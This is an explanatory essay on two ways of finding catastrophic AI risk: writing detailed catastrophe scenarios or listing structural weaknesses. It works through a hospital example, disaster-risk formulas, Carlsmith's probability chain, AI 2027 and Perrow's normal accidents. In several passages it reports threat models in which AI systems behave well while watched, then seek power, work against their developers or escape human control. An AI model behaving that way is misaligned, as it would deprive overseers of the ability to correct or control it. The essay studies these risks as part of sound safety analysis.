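# Finding AI Risks by Structural Vulnerability or by Catastrophe Scenario

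## Two ways of looking for danger in AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems will cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by killing many people or permanently escaping human control. Such harm has few or no precedents, so researchers cannot rely on counting past cases and instead look for danger in two main ways. The scenario method starts from a causal story that runs from a first event to a catastrophe. The vulnerability method starts from a system's weak points, without specifying what might cause them to fail.

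### One hospital system, analysed twice

Suppose that every hospital in a country relies on the same AI model to schedule care and to check prescriptions.

An analyst who uses the scenario method writes a chain of events. On a Sunday night, the supplier sends out a faulty update. The model stops accounting for weak kidneys and approves doses that patients with weak kidneys cannot clear from their blood. Doctors are used to the model's check, so they sign. Because the model no longer counts these patients as at risk, it also cancels their follow-up blood tests, and nobody notices the overdoses for nine days. By then, patients have died in dozens of hospitals, and each hospital has mistaken its own deaths for ordinary ones.

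Each step in that chain suggests a precaution. The supplier could send each update to two hospitals first. Before anyone uses the new version, a tester could run it on a few hundred prescriptions that pharmacists know are dangerous. The story also shows that one model does both jobs, so its mistake in scheduling hides its mistake in prescribing. An inventory might miss this connection.

An analyst who uses the vulnerability method reports that the hospitals have one supplier, no manual fallback and no independent check on the model's output, without describing how a disaster would unfold. These weaknesses are the same whether the cause of failure is a bad update, a criminal with a stolen password, the supplier's bankruptcy or a flood in a data centre. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a standard example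 from computer security, in which a single server goes offline for any of five reasons: an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrative error, a hardware fault or a power cut. Someone who has arranged a spare server on separate power, under separate control, does not need to predict which of these will happen. The hospital list does not include a date, a death toll or any reason to think that something will go wrong this year.

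Six terms recur in both kinds of analysis.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | An AI model that can approve a dangerous dose |
| Trigger | The particular event that sets off a crisis (economists call it a shock) | The Sunday-night update |
| Vulnerability | A property of a system that makes harm more likely or larger once a trigger occurs | Wards that cannot run without the model |
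| Exposure | The people, assets and functions that a hazard can reach | Every patient whose care passes through the model |
| Concentration | The degree to which many activities depend on one or a few suppliers, models or facilities | One model for all the hospitals |
| Safeguard | A measure that prevents, detects, limits or repairs harm | A pharmacist who checks doses without the model |

Hazard and trigger are easy to confuse, but the hazard lasts as long as the hospitals use the model, while the trigger happens on a particular date. The official United Nations definition of a hazard, in *Hazard* from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers human activities as well as natural processes. Concentration, which economists measure with numerical indices, makes one bad update a national event. If forty suppliers served the same hospitals, the same fault would reach perhaps a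 fortieth of the patients.

### The risk formula

Disaster researchers tie three of these terms together in a formula, which PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk*, an introduction for people who work on disasters, sets out with the factors in a slightly different order:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Analysts can put numbers on hazard, exposure and vulnerability for floods and earthquakes. For a flood, hazard is the yearly probability of a flood of a certain depth at a certain place, exposure is the value of the buildings there, and vulnerability is the share of that value that water of that depth destroys. If the houses on a street are worth $50 million in total, and a flood that happens once in a hundred years on average would destroy one fifth of that value, the risk is 0.01 per year × 0.2 × $50 million, or $100,000 a year. A fuller model repeats the calculation for each depth of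 water and adds up the results.

The hospitals have no comparable hundred-year record of faulty updates, because the supplier released the model only last spring, so nobody could defend a value for the first factor. The second factor has no single value, because the share of patients harmed depends on whether the model stops responding, which everyone notices, or keeps giving wrong answers, which they may not notice. The factors also overlap. Dependence on one supplier increases exposure, and it also increases vulnerability because the hospitals have nobody else to turn to, so a careless analyst would count it twice.

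So for AI the formula is a guide to thinking and seldom a calculation with real units. Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to disaster research for the forecasting and effective altruism communities, warns that it is not meant as an equation to plug numbers into, and prefers to say that risk is some function of its parts. Cooke's version also includes people's capacity to cope and their response on the day. The official UN definition, in UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), includes capacity too. Capacity and response both matter in the hospitals. Pharmacists' ability to work out a dose by hand is a capacity, and it fades if they never practise. A response can itself do damage. If a minister orders every hospital to switch off the model at once, the overdoses stop, but the hospitals also lose their operating schedule.

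The multiplication in the formula is meaningful in one respect, since a zero in any factor makes the whole product zero. Roger Johnston, a security specialist who worked on vulnerability assessment at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, made the same point in *Being Vulnerable to the Threat of Confusing Threats with Vulnerabilities* (2010). He wrote that adversaries would not succeed without vulnerabilities, and that vulnerabilities would not matter without threats. Someone who can do nothing about a hazard, or cannot even name it, may therefore still reduce the risk by working on the other two factors. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas have applied this reasoning to existential risk, meaning risk to the survival or long-term future of humanity.

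How much can be gained that way is an empirical question, and the answer varies by case. Cooke holds that the outcome of an event usually depends more on vulnerabilities than on hazards. But in a 2023 study of future drought risk, summarised by PreventionWeb, Hossein Tabari and colleagues found that the hazard itself was the main driver at every level of severity and in every future they modelled. Exposure and vulnerability generally contributed more in countries where the risk was rising than in those where it was falling.

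### What "threat model" means

People in AI safety usually say "threat model" rather than "scenario method". They borrowed "threat model" from another field, where it can mean nearly the opposite.

*Threat Models (AI)* on LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI safety discussion takes place, defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, defines it more strictly in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, as a combination of a development model, which describes how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and a risk model, which describes how that system leads to existential catastrophe.

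He wants both because one half is needed to find remedies and the other to judge how likely the danger is. One risk model is the old picture of an AI as a utility maximiser, a system that pursues as much as possible of some quantity and therefore gathers power and resources and resists being switched off. Remedies follow from this picture, such as building systems that optimise only mildly or having them learn their goal from human behaviour. But it leaves out how engineers would come to make such a system, so it gives no basis for judging how likely one is. The opposite case is a forecast that powerful AI will grow out of language models, or out of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. People can argue about how likely that is, but no remedy follows because the forecast doesn't describe what goes wrong.

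Shah's own candidate has both parts. Neural networks trained on many different tasks develop general skills. Then the world changes, for instance through a pandemic, and such a system uses its general reasoning to adapt. It still has large effects but no longer does what people want. Shah derived specific work from this, such as searching during training for cases where a system adapts badly, or having it recognise unfamiliar situations and revert to a safe routine. Shah also conceded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either kind of model.

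The story fits the hospitals fairly well. A scheduling model trained on data from ordinary years keeps assigning beds during an outbreak of a new disease by rules that no longer suit the patients. The cause is unrelated to a faulty update, but the damage comes through the same single supplier, missing fallback and missing check.

*Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey, applies this kind of standard to published stories. It faults Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for having no development model, which makes concrete research questions hard to find. Ajeya Cotra's account does have one. In it, a company trains a single model, "Alex", with human feedback on varied tasks, and Alex behaves well while people are in control but seeks power once their control slips. But the reviewers suspected that some of Cotra's detail was unnecessary, because any training method that produced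 a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat. They also listed the Carlsmith report's inclusion of many other threat models as a strength, while adding that it might be a weakness too.

In computer security the phrase is older and looser. Adam Shostack, who worked on secure software development at Microsoft, uses the example of a house in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* to explain that an analysis can begin in several places. It can begin with the assets, such as jewellery and irreplaceable photographs, and ask how someone might get at them. It can also begin with the attackers, such as burglars, or with the design, including the walls, a picture window and a tree that is easy to climb. Shostack thought that starting from attackers works well against a foreign army with a known doctrine and less well against a loose group of anonymous hackers. Microsoft's process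 started from the design. Engineers drew a diagram of the software, marked the boundaries where trusted parts meet untrusted ones, and asked what could go wrong with each element.

Shostack also distinguished between two similar questions. "What's your threat model?" is about requirements, meaning what the system has to withstand. "Have you threat modeled that component?" is about whether somebody has reviewed the design. Microsoft almost always used the term in this second sense, which is close to the vulnerability method. The wider sense has since come back into AI policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review commissioned by the UK government, includes "threat modeling to identify vulnerabilities" among good practices, as quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. When AI safety researchers argue about threat models,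 though, they usually mean catastrophe scenarios.

### Where the two methods meet

The division between the two approaches is less sharp than this may suggest. NIST distinguishes analyses that start from threats, assets or vulnerabilities, but notes that they all involve the same factors and tasks, in a different order. According to NIST, the starting point can still bias the results, so that some risks are never identified, and repeating the analysis from another starting point improves it.

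The more fundamental reason the methods overlap is that every list of vulnerabilities depends on scenarios. Johnston, who otherwise favours studying vulnerabilities, notes that assessors often list a public road near a secure facility as a vulnerability. Johnston considers the road a mere attribute until someone pairs it with an attack, such as a truck bomb or an insider throwing stolen goods over the fence to a waiting vehicle. The right countermeasure depends on the attack, and an assessor who has not considered one can only recommend removing the road.

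"No manual fallback" works the same way. Paper charts and a practised routine are the remedy if the model goes down, but if it quietly approves wrong doses, nobody will know to use them, and only an independent check would help. The analyst who recorded both weaknesses had both kinds of harm in mind, if only vaguely. The scenario writer, in turn, relies on a structural weakness, since a bad update kills people across a whole country only if the whole country uses the model.

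The two methods are therefore ends of a range, and most real analyses fall somewhere between them. Johnston offers a rough test for placing an analysis on that range. If it is a short table of dangers that have made-up probabilities and would each take a major effort to fix, it is a threat assessment, whatever its title. A true vulnerability assessment lists dozens or hundreds of very specific weaknesses, many of them cheap to fix. The hospital list has three broad entries, so by this test it is only a beginning. A thorough assessor would also find specific weaknesses, such as a dose table that only the supplier can edit and a night pharmacist whose old login no longer works.

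Two questions matter in choosing how much to rely on structural vulnerabilities and how much on catastrophe scenarios. The first is which method better anticipates new kinds of AI failure. A method anticipates a failure if someone using it beforehand would have identified either the failure itself or the weakness that let it cause harm. The second question is which method better persuades the people who would have to pay for a second supplier or delay an update.

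Johnston wrote in *Sunday Security Maxim* that threats are hard to predict but "great for scaring an organization into action", whereas vulnerabilities are not so hard to find but it is usually difficult to get anybody to do anything about them. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, offered without data, and it grew out of guarding buildings and equipment against people. Johnston thought threats were harder to study because analysts have to speculate about adversaries who are somewhere else and may not exist. By contrast, engineers can test an AI model already in use, as they would test a lock. But scenario writers have to speculate about the models of three years from now at least as much as Johnston's analysts did about adversaries.

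## The case for detailed scenarios

Researchers who prefer the scenario method admit that they are speculating, but they argue that anyone who worries about an unprecedented catastrophe is too, and that other people can at least use a written chain of events. Each step is a place where a safeguard could act. The writer has to state assumptions that a general argument leaves hidden, and readers can put probabilities on the steps and compare them with what happens.

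These researchers are reacting to arguments that avoid detail. Some people believe that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone unless its builders gave it the right goals. When asked how, they answer that the method doesn't matter, just as an amateur who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can safely predict the result. The usual reply is that Carlsen begins with a full set of pieces, while an AI would first have to obtain laboratories, factories or weapons, and might fail. Some routes are also easier than others. In published stories of AI takeover, the systems release engineered germs, launch nuclear missiles or use up the farmland and drinking water that people need, and governments could start guarding those routes now.

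Critics of detailed scenarios can reply that a superintelligence would find a route to catastrophe that nobody had guarded. This objection is strong if the AI can do anything physically possible, but much weaker if it is only better than people at many tasks.

### Where a safeguard would act

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) traced six dangers from beginning to end: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. For each, Chin named a hazard, an event and a consequence, drew the steps between them as a flowchart, and considered whether safeguards belong near the hazard or near the harm.

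The pathway for gradual loss of control starts with AI systems that can do many kinds of work. Because the systems are useful, people adopt them widely. The systems then displace people from paid jobs, which is the event in Chin's scheme. People without wages cannot afford what they need to survive, and in the end humans lose their autonomy. Chin found few ways to intervene at the start of this chain, because most people want capable AI. The safeguards have to come later, in how a society brings AI into its economy and provides for people who have lost their jobs.

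The biological pathway offers more places to intervene than sudden loss of control does. In the biological pathway, a malicious person gets hold of a biological design tool, uses it to design and produce a dangerous agent, and releases it. Developers can limit what the tool can do, and health authorities can make a pandemic less likely or less severe. For sudden loss of control, Chin put almost all the safeguards early in the pathway, such as halting development when a model is close to automating AI research to a dangerous degree. A health agency can therefore do a lot about the biological pathway but almost nothing about a sudden takeover. This difference is hard to see when both are called "catastrophic AI risk".

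Chin drew only one scenario for each danger, chose the six dangers because people often discuss them, and gave no probabilities. The flowcharts can therefore help someone find where to put a safeguard, but not decide whether it is worth the money. The pathway for conflict between states follows the vulnerability method, because Chin left the triggering event open. In it, a race to build AI makes the world unstable, and after that almost anything could start a war.

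### Writing out the assumptions

A scenario can also test a plan. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each government or company in the story is acting in its own interests.

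The group's best example comes from a scenario it wrote itself. Its writers wanted the story to include an agreement between the United States and China to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying compliance, much of which did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities to match. But verification is a familiar problem in arms control, and a good checklist might also have identified it.

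Another example is laws that make AI developers liable for harm. Suppose a company has an AI it does not trust, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can keep using the AI and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose its lead. The group could not find a point in this story where a liability law would change the outcome. A defender of liability can reply that the law is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI. The two sides would then be arguing about which future is more likely, which the group considers a better argument.

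The pause story grew into the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July 2026, and Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A* introduced it as an example of scenario scrutiny.

A chain of claims also lets people assign a probability to each step. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI has six claims, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gave 65% to the first, that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems which plan, understand their strategic position and outperform the best humans at important tasks. Multiplying all six probabilities gave him a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070. The other five therefore multiply to about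 8%, an average of roughly 60% each. Someone who thinks the total should be 50% can see which of the six probabilities they disagree with. Google DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* lists this as one of the report's strengths.

### How the AI Futures Project built *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it builds a series of models from Agent-0 to Agent-5, with a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, close behind.

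The writers first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and repeated the process. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending.

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 relies heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI in the story speeds up AI research, so extending past trends no longer works. The scenario uses milestones instead: an AI that can do the job of the best human programmer in March 2027, one that can do all of an AI researcher's mental work in August, and superintelligence in December. The gap between milestones is an estimate of how long humans alone would need, shortened to allow for help from AI. If people would need a year and AI has made the work ten times as fast, the gap is about five weeks. A small error in the multiplier can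 therefore move the ending by months. FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group, supplied independent estimates.

The writers also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, the companies and the AI. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built its superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last moment in the story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, there are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated into a world war. The players are useful because each one pursues the interests of a role, whereas a lone author can easily make everybody cooperate with the plot.

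The writers first finished an ending in which OpenBrain races ahead, then added a more hopeful one that branches from the same point in the story. At that point, OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is working against them, somebody has leaked their memo, and a committee from the company and the government must decide whether to stop using the model. The writers needed several drafts to work out what would most likely leave humans in control from there. More than 100 people commented on the scenario, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. On publication, the group offered $100 for each error a reader found and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

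The writers were open about how quickly their confidence fell. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they thought progress during that year could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story. By the point in the story when the memo leaks, they compared their task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, a comparison others use to argue against detail. They continued anyway because they thought much of the project's value would be lost if they ended with a general claim that the AI finds some way to win.

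Dates and quantities also make a scenario easy to score. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026, though Alexander is not a neutral judge.

### A looser story

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave far less detail. He told two connected stories. In one, institutions use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce the number of complaints without reducing crime, and companies increase their profits by manipulating customers. People notice and correct these problems until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

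In the other story, training happens to produce some AI systems that seek influence. Such systems score well in training, because doing what people want is a good way to gain influence while people are in charge. They make themselves useful, and society comes to depend on them. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems go wrong, the disruption causes others to go wrong, and people cannot get control back.

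Christiano gave no dates and did not choose between the triggers. He wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe will "necessarily be highly unlikely". His argument requires only the general claims that training will often produce influence-seeking systems, that people will fail to weed them out, and that society will depend heavily on automation. Dependence on automation is a vulnerability, so the essay is closer to the middle of the range than *AI 2027* is. Its argument can also still hold after many surprises about which company leads or which year matters.

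But a loose story is harder to examine. *Threat Model Literature Review* objects that Christiano did not specify which systems people would automate or how those systems would go wrong, which makes it hard to judge how likely the cascade is. The reviewers also wondered why governments would not simply keep humans in charge of military decisions. *AI 2027* gives readers more specific claims to dispute. For example, OpenBrain lets Agent-4 run the company's cybersecurity because the model is superb at hacking and the company fears Chinese spies.

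Christiano has also guessed at why so few people write concrete stories. Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so people doubt that it is useful. Nobody is sure what to do with a finished story, and most researchers have another project they find more exciting. A story written in a reasonable amount of time will contain something that looks obviously wrong to a reader with the right background, and the writer may expect critics to use the mistake against the whole view. The work is also slow and hard, and many people who think about the distant future expect AI to improve so fast that there is little to narrate. Most of these reasons only explain why writers stay away, but the near certainty of being wrong is more serious because it counts against the method itself.

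### The cost of each extra detail

A scenario can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. Suppose that a scenario has five steps, and that each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%.

People can judge a scenario more probable when it has more detail, even though adding detail never raises its probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. The version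 with the invasion cannot be more probable, because it also requires the break in relations. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% with the invasion and 0.14% without it. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, so the break seemed more than three times as likely.

Nobody in that experiment saw both versions, so no single analyst contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make this mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, even when they can compare the options. They described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of the students.

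Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied the finding to predictions in his essay *Burdensome Details*. Extra details make a forecast more convincing but can only make it less probable, so he advised readers to require separate evidence for each one. The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, it warns that people who write a detailed scenario may overestimate its likelihood because they can picture it easily, and it suggests that perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario is becoming too attached to it.

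Defenders of the method reply that a scenario is a sample from a much larger set. If there were twenty mutually exclusive catastrophe scenarios, each with a probability of 2%, any one of them would be 98% likely to be wrong, but the chance that one of them would come true would be 40%. The arithmetic is correct, though nobody has counted the real scenarios. It also depends on the scenarios being mutually exclusive, because if two could happen in the same future, adding their probabilities would count that future twice.

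The reply implies that a good scenario is useful for finding a step that many paths share, even if that particular scenario never happens. Suppose that twelve of the twenty paths include the theft of an AI model. A safeguard that always prevented theft would remove up to 24 of the 40 percentage points, or fewer if some of the thieves had another way to proceed. Details that belong to only one scenario are much less useful.

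It also follows that one should write several scenarios. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) consulted experts and systematically combined the main uncertainties to produce the five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, including one in which AI capabilities level off. Their publisher, the Centre for Future Generations, contrasts such sets with a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, now head of the AI Futures Project, that follows a single line of events.

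Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can also make the scenario look less likely than it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Steps are usually related, however. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. If five steps are each estimated at 80%, multiplying gives 33% for the whole chain. But if all five depend on the same skill, the chance may be much nearer to 80% than to 33%. Correcting for this takes a lot of work, because five steps make ten pairs that might be related, and ten steps make forty-five.

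Caution can also lower the estimate. The DeepMind reviewers suspected that Carlsmith's method gave too low a figure because people are reluctant to assign any claim a probability near 100%. Someone who gives 95% to each of ten steps that are in fact certain will get about 60% after multiplying them.

### The stories nobody has written

Even a perfect estimate for every known scenario would leave out the unknown ones. An August 2020 survey of prominent researchers in AI safety and governance gives some idea of how much risk they thought the known scenarios missed. The organisers wrote to 135 people and received 75 replies. They asked each person to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability between five well-known scenarios and "other". The five were a single hostile superintelligence, the two stories from Christiano's essay, a war made worse by AI,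 and deliberate misuse.

The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other" was 20%, and the mean was 25%. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had never appeared in public. By the researchers' average estimate, completely preventing all five well-known scenarios would therefore leave about a quarter of the risk.

The respondents also disagreed with one another. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while almost all respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. These opinions predate ChatGPT, and the share for "other" might be different today.

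The organisers concluded that researchers should explore more scenarios. Someone who favours the vulnerability method could take the same figures as a reason to stop depending on lists of scenarios. More scenarios would reduce the gap, but nobody would know by how much because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, there is no objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough.

They also found that research on catastrophic AI risk remains mostly qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios. Malcolm Murray and colleagues propose splitting a scenario into the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. For example, if criminals make ten attempts a year on a target, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success does $20 million of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI doubles both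 the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected loss rises to $40 million a year. The baseline numbers come from historical records, and experts use an AI model's test scores to estimate how much the model would raise each one.

The experts have little evidence to work from. A test score can show that a model has a skill, but not how often people will use it to do harm. Few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Defenders and attackers change their tactics while the risk model stays the same. Nobody can check the result against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none, and the near misses are poorly documented. Nuclear engineers, who developed much of this mathematics, could at least list most of the ways a reactor might fail.

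Participants in the workshop thought that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, because the scenarios cover only part of the danger. Such estimates can still help someone choose between safeguards, since two models may produce the same ranking of safeguards even if their damage figures differ widely. But a regulator deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release needs an upper bound, which an incomplete list of scenarios cannot provide.

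## The case for finding weaknesses without a story

People who favour the vulnerability method argue that a disaster can have a great many triggers, most of them unpredictable, but that the weak points that let those triggers do damage are fewer and already exist. Inspectors can therefore look for weak points now, even if their list of scenarios is incomplete. One repair may also work against many triggers, including some that nobody has thought of.

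Suppose twenty different events would each cause a disaster in the hospitals that rely on one AI model, and each has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The hospitals can expect 0.2 disasters a year, or one every five years. If their managers have thought of only five of the events and prevent those five completely, the hospitals can still expect 0.15 disasters a year. If the hospitals instead practise a manual fallback that averts half of all disasters, whatever the cause, they can expect 0.1 a year without having to identify any of the events.

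The argument assumes that the fallback helps "whatever the cause", but paper charts do not help when the model approves wrong doses without anyone noticing. If the fallback averts half of the disasters from only eight of the twenty events, the hospitals can expect 0.16 disasters a year, which is slightly worse than preventing the five known events. So the vulnerability method works best when many triggers cause harm through the same weak point.

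### Accidents that come from the design

The sociologist Charles Perrow looked for such weak points in the design of large technical systems. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) traces this work to a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which led to the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow blamed interactive complexity, which means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that designers didn't expect and operators can't follow, and tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a patient-safety summary, describes a major accident in some systems with these properties as almost inevitable, whatever precautions people take. Such accidents are called "normal" because they follow from the design, however rarely they happen.

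The hospitals have both properties. The model's mistakes in scheduling hide its mistakes in prescribing, and one update reaches every ward on the same night.

Perrow's remedy is to divide a system into modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. The 2012 essay compares two American textile industries of the 19th century. In New England, huge mills owned whole towns and the water that drove the machines, and they were vulnerable to fires, floods and downturns. Around Philadelphia, an industry of about the same size was made up of small family firms, and when one failed, its workers moved to another nearby. This structure limited the damage when one firm failed, but it didn't protect the industry against a trigger that reached every firm. Both industries declined at the end of the century because of foreign competition and cheaper labour in the southern states.

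Forty AI suppliers would be little safer than one if they all rented the same underlying model. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason.

In 1984 Perrow also expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But he does not count Chernobyl or Fukushima (2011) as normal accidents, which happen even though everyone tries hard to be safe. He thinks complexity and coupling contributed to both disasters but did not cause them, so his forecast came true partly for a reason outside his theory. Somebody had already described what would trigger the Fukushima disaster, and the company that ran the plant eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

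Safeguards can also add complexity. Princeton University Press, which publishes Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. If the hospitals bought a second AI model to check the first, doctors might stop checking either.

### Smaller targets

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow paid more attention to how much a disaster can destroy. He blamed three kinds of concentration, which *American Scientist* lists as energy (including explosive and toxic substances), populations, and economic and political power.

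One of Perrow's examples is the chlorine that American railways carried through cities in 90-ton tank cars. A tornado, an industrial accident or a terrorist's bomb could release the gas and endanger up to seven million people. Putting less chlorine in each shipment and sending the trains around cities would both help against all three. Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, found neither proposal in the US government's security plan for freight rail, which recommended secure storage areas, faster journeys and fewer unattended tank cars. Secure storage may prevent a bombing, but it would not protect the tank cars from a tornado.

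A less obvious drawback of smaller shipments is that more cars can leak. If a railway replaces one 90-ton car with nine 10-ton cars, and each is as likely to leak as the large one was, the expected quantity of escaped gas stays the same. The change reduces harm only if harm grows faster than the size of the leak, for instance because firefighters can contain 10 tons but not 90.

### Measuring fragility without a forecast

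Economists can sometimes measure whether harm grows faster than its cause. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, proposed a test for banks and governments in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund. It compares what a system loses when a stress gets worse with what it gains when the stress eases by the same amount:

H = [f(x + d) + f(x − d)] / 2 − f(x)

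Here x is the level of stress, d is the change in it, and f is the gain at each level, with losses counted as negative gains. If H is clearly negative, adding stress hurts the system more than removing the same amount helps it, and the system is fragile.

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists check 90 prescriptions an hour. They can handle up to 100 without missing any, but at 110 they miss 50 checks an hour. If the load alternates between 70 and 110, they miss an average of 25 checks an hour, whereas they would miss none at a steady 90, which is the same average load. With d = 20, H = (−50 + 0)/2 − 0 = −25. Calculating H doesn't require predicting whether the extra work will come from an epidemic, a software failure or staff illness.

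Size can make a system fragile in this sense. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's unauthorised bets and sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days. The sale pushed prices down, so the bank lost far more than it would have on ten separate sales of $7 billion.

The test can work even with an inaccurate model. Taleb and colleagues compare such a model to a faulty tape measure, which gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. They tried the idea on 12 large American banks, identified only by number. They started from a stress test, which calculates how an institution would fare under a specified adverse event, in this case almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016. Bank 6's main capital ratio fell by 15.1 percentage points, the second-largest drop, while Bank 3's fell by 8.5.

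They then repeated the test with credit growth, credit losses and income all worse by twice their mean deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary, and again with all three better by the same amount. Bank 3 lost another 19.5 points in the worse case and regained only 6.2 in the better one, so its H was −6.6. Bank 6 lost 3.1 points and regained 1.7, so its H was −0.7. A supervisor with only the original results would have worried more about Bank 6, although Bank 3 stood to lose much more in a recession worse than the one in the test.

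But the analyst still has to choose x and d. With d = 10, the pharmacists face at most 100 prescriptions, so H is zero and the test misses the problem. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious rule for when to stop trying other values. The analyst also has to choose which stress to vary, so the test still requires some idea of what could go wrong, even though it doesn't require probabilities.

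The test also requires a rough model of f. Balance sheets can provide one for banks, and a hospital can get one by timing its pharmacists. Nobody has a comparable model of how a whole society would respond to more capable AI, so for now the test suits particular services that depend on AI better than it suits existential risk.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Research on existential risk has mostly focused on hazards that could destroy humanity by themselves, such as nuclear war or a hostile superintelligence. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first appeared in 2018) argues that catastrophe does not require such a hazard, because a minor trigger may be enough if a society is already vulnerable and exposed. It calls slow collapses of this kind "boring apocalypses" and compares them with the decline of past civilisations.

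They sort vulnerabilities into four classes by how they arise.

| Class | How it arises | Example from Liu and colleagues | In the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | From human existence itself | People need a steady supply of food, water and air | Some patients' kidneys cannot clear a drug |
| Passive | Nobody has built a defence | There is no asteroid defence programme | There is no manual fallback |
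| Active | People built something without enough care | Computer chips in use everywhere share a security flaw | One supplier serves every hospital |
| Intended | Somebody keeps the weakness for a purpose | Intelligence services leave software flaws open so that they can use them | The supplier keeps a login that lets it change dose tables overnight |

Passive, active and intended vulnerabilities correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention, and the classes are useful mainly because they call for different remedies. Fixing an omission takes money and people to do the work, whereas an intended vulnerability benefits someone, who will resist the fix. Liu and colleagues give the example of nuclear forces that are ready to launch on a warning, which increase the danger of an accidental war but which their governments believe also deter an attack. The law can do hardly anything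 about an ontological vulnerability.

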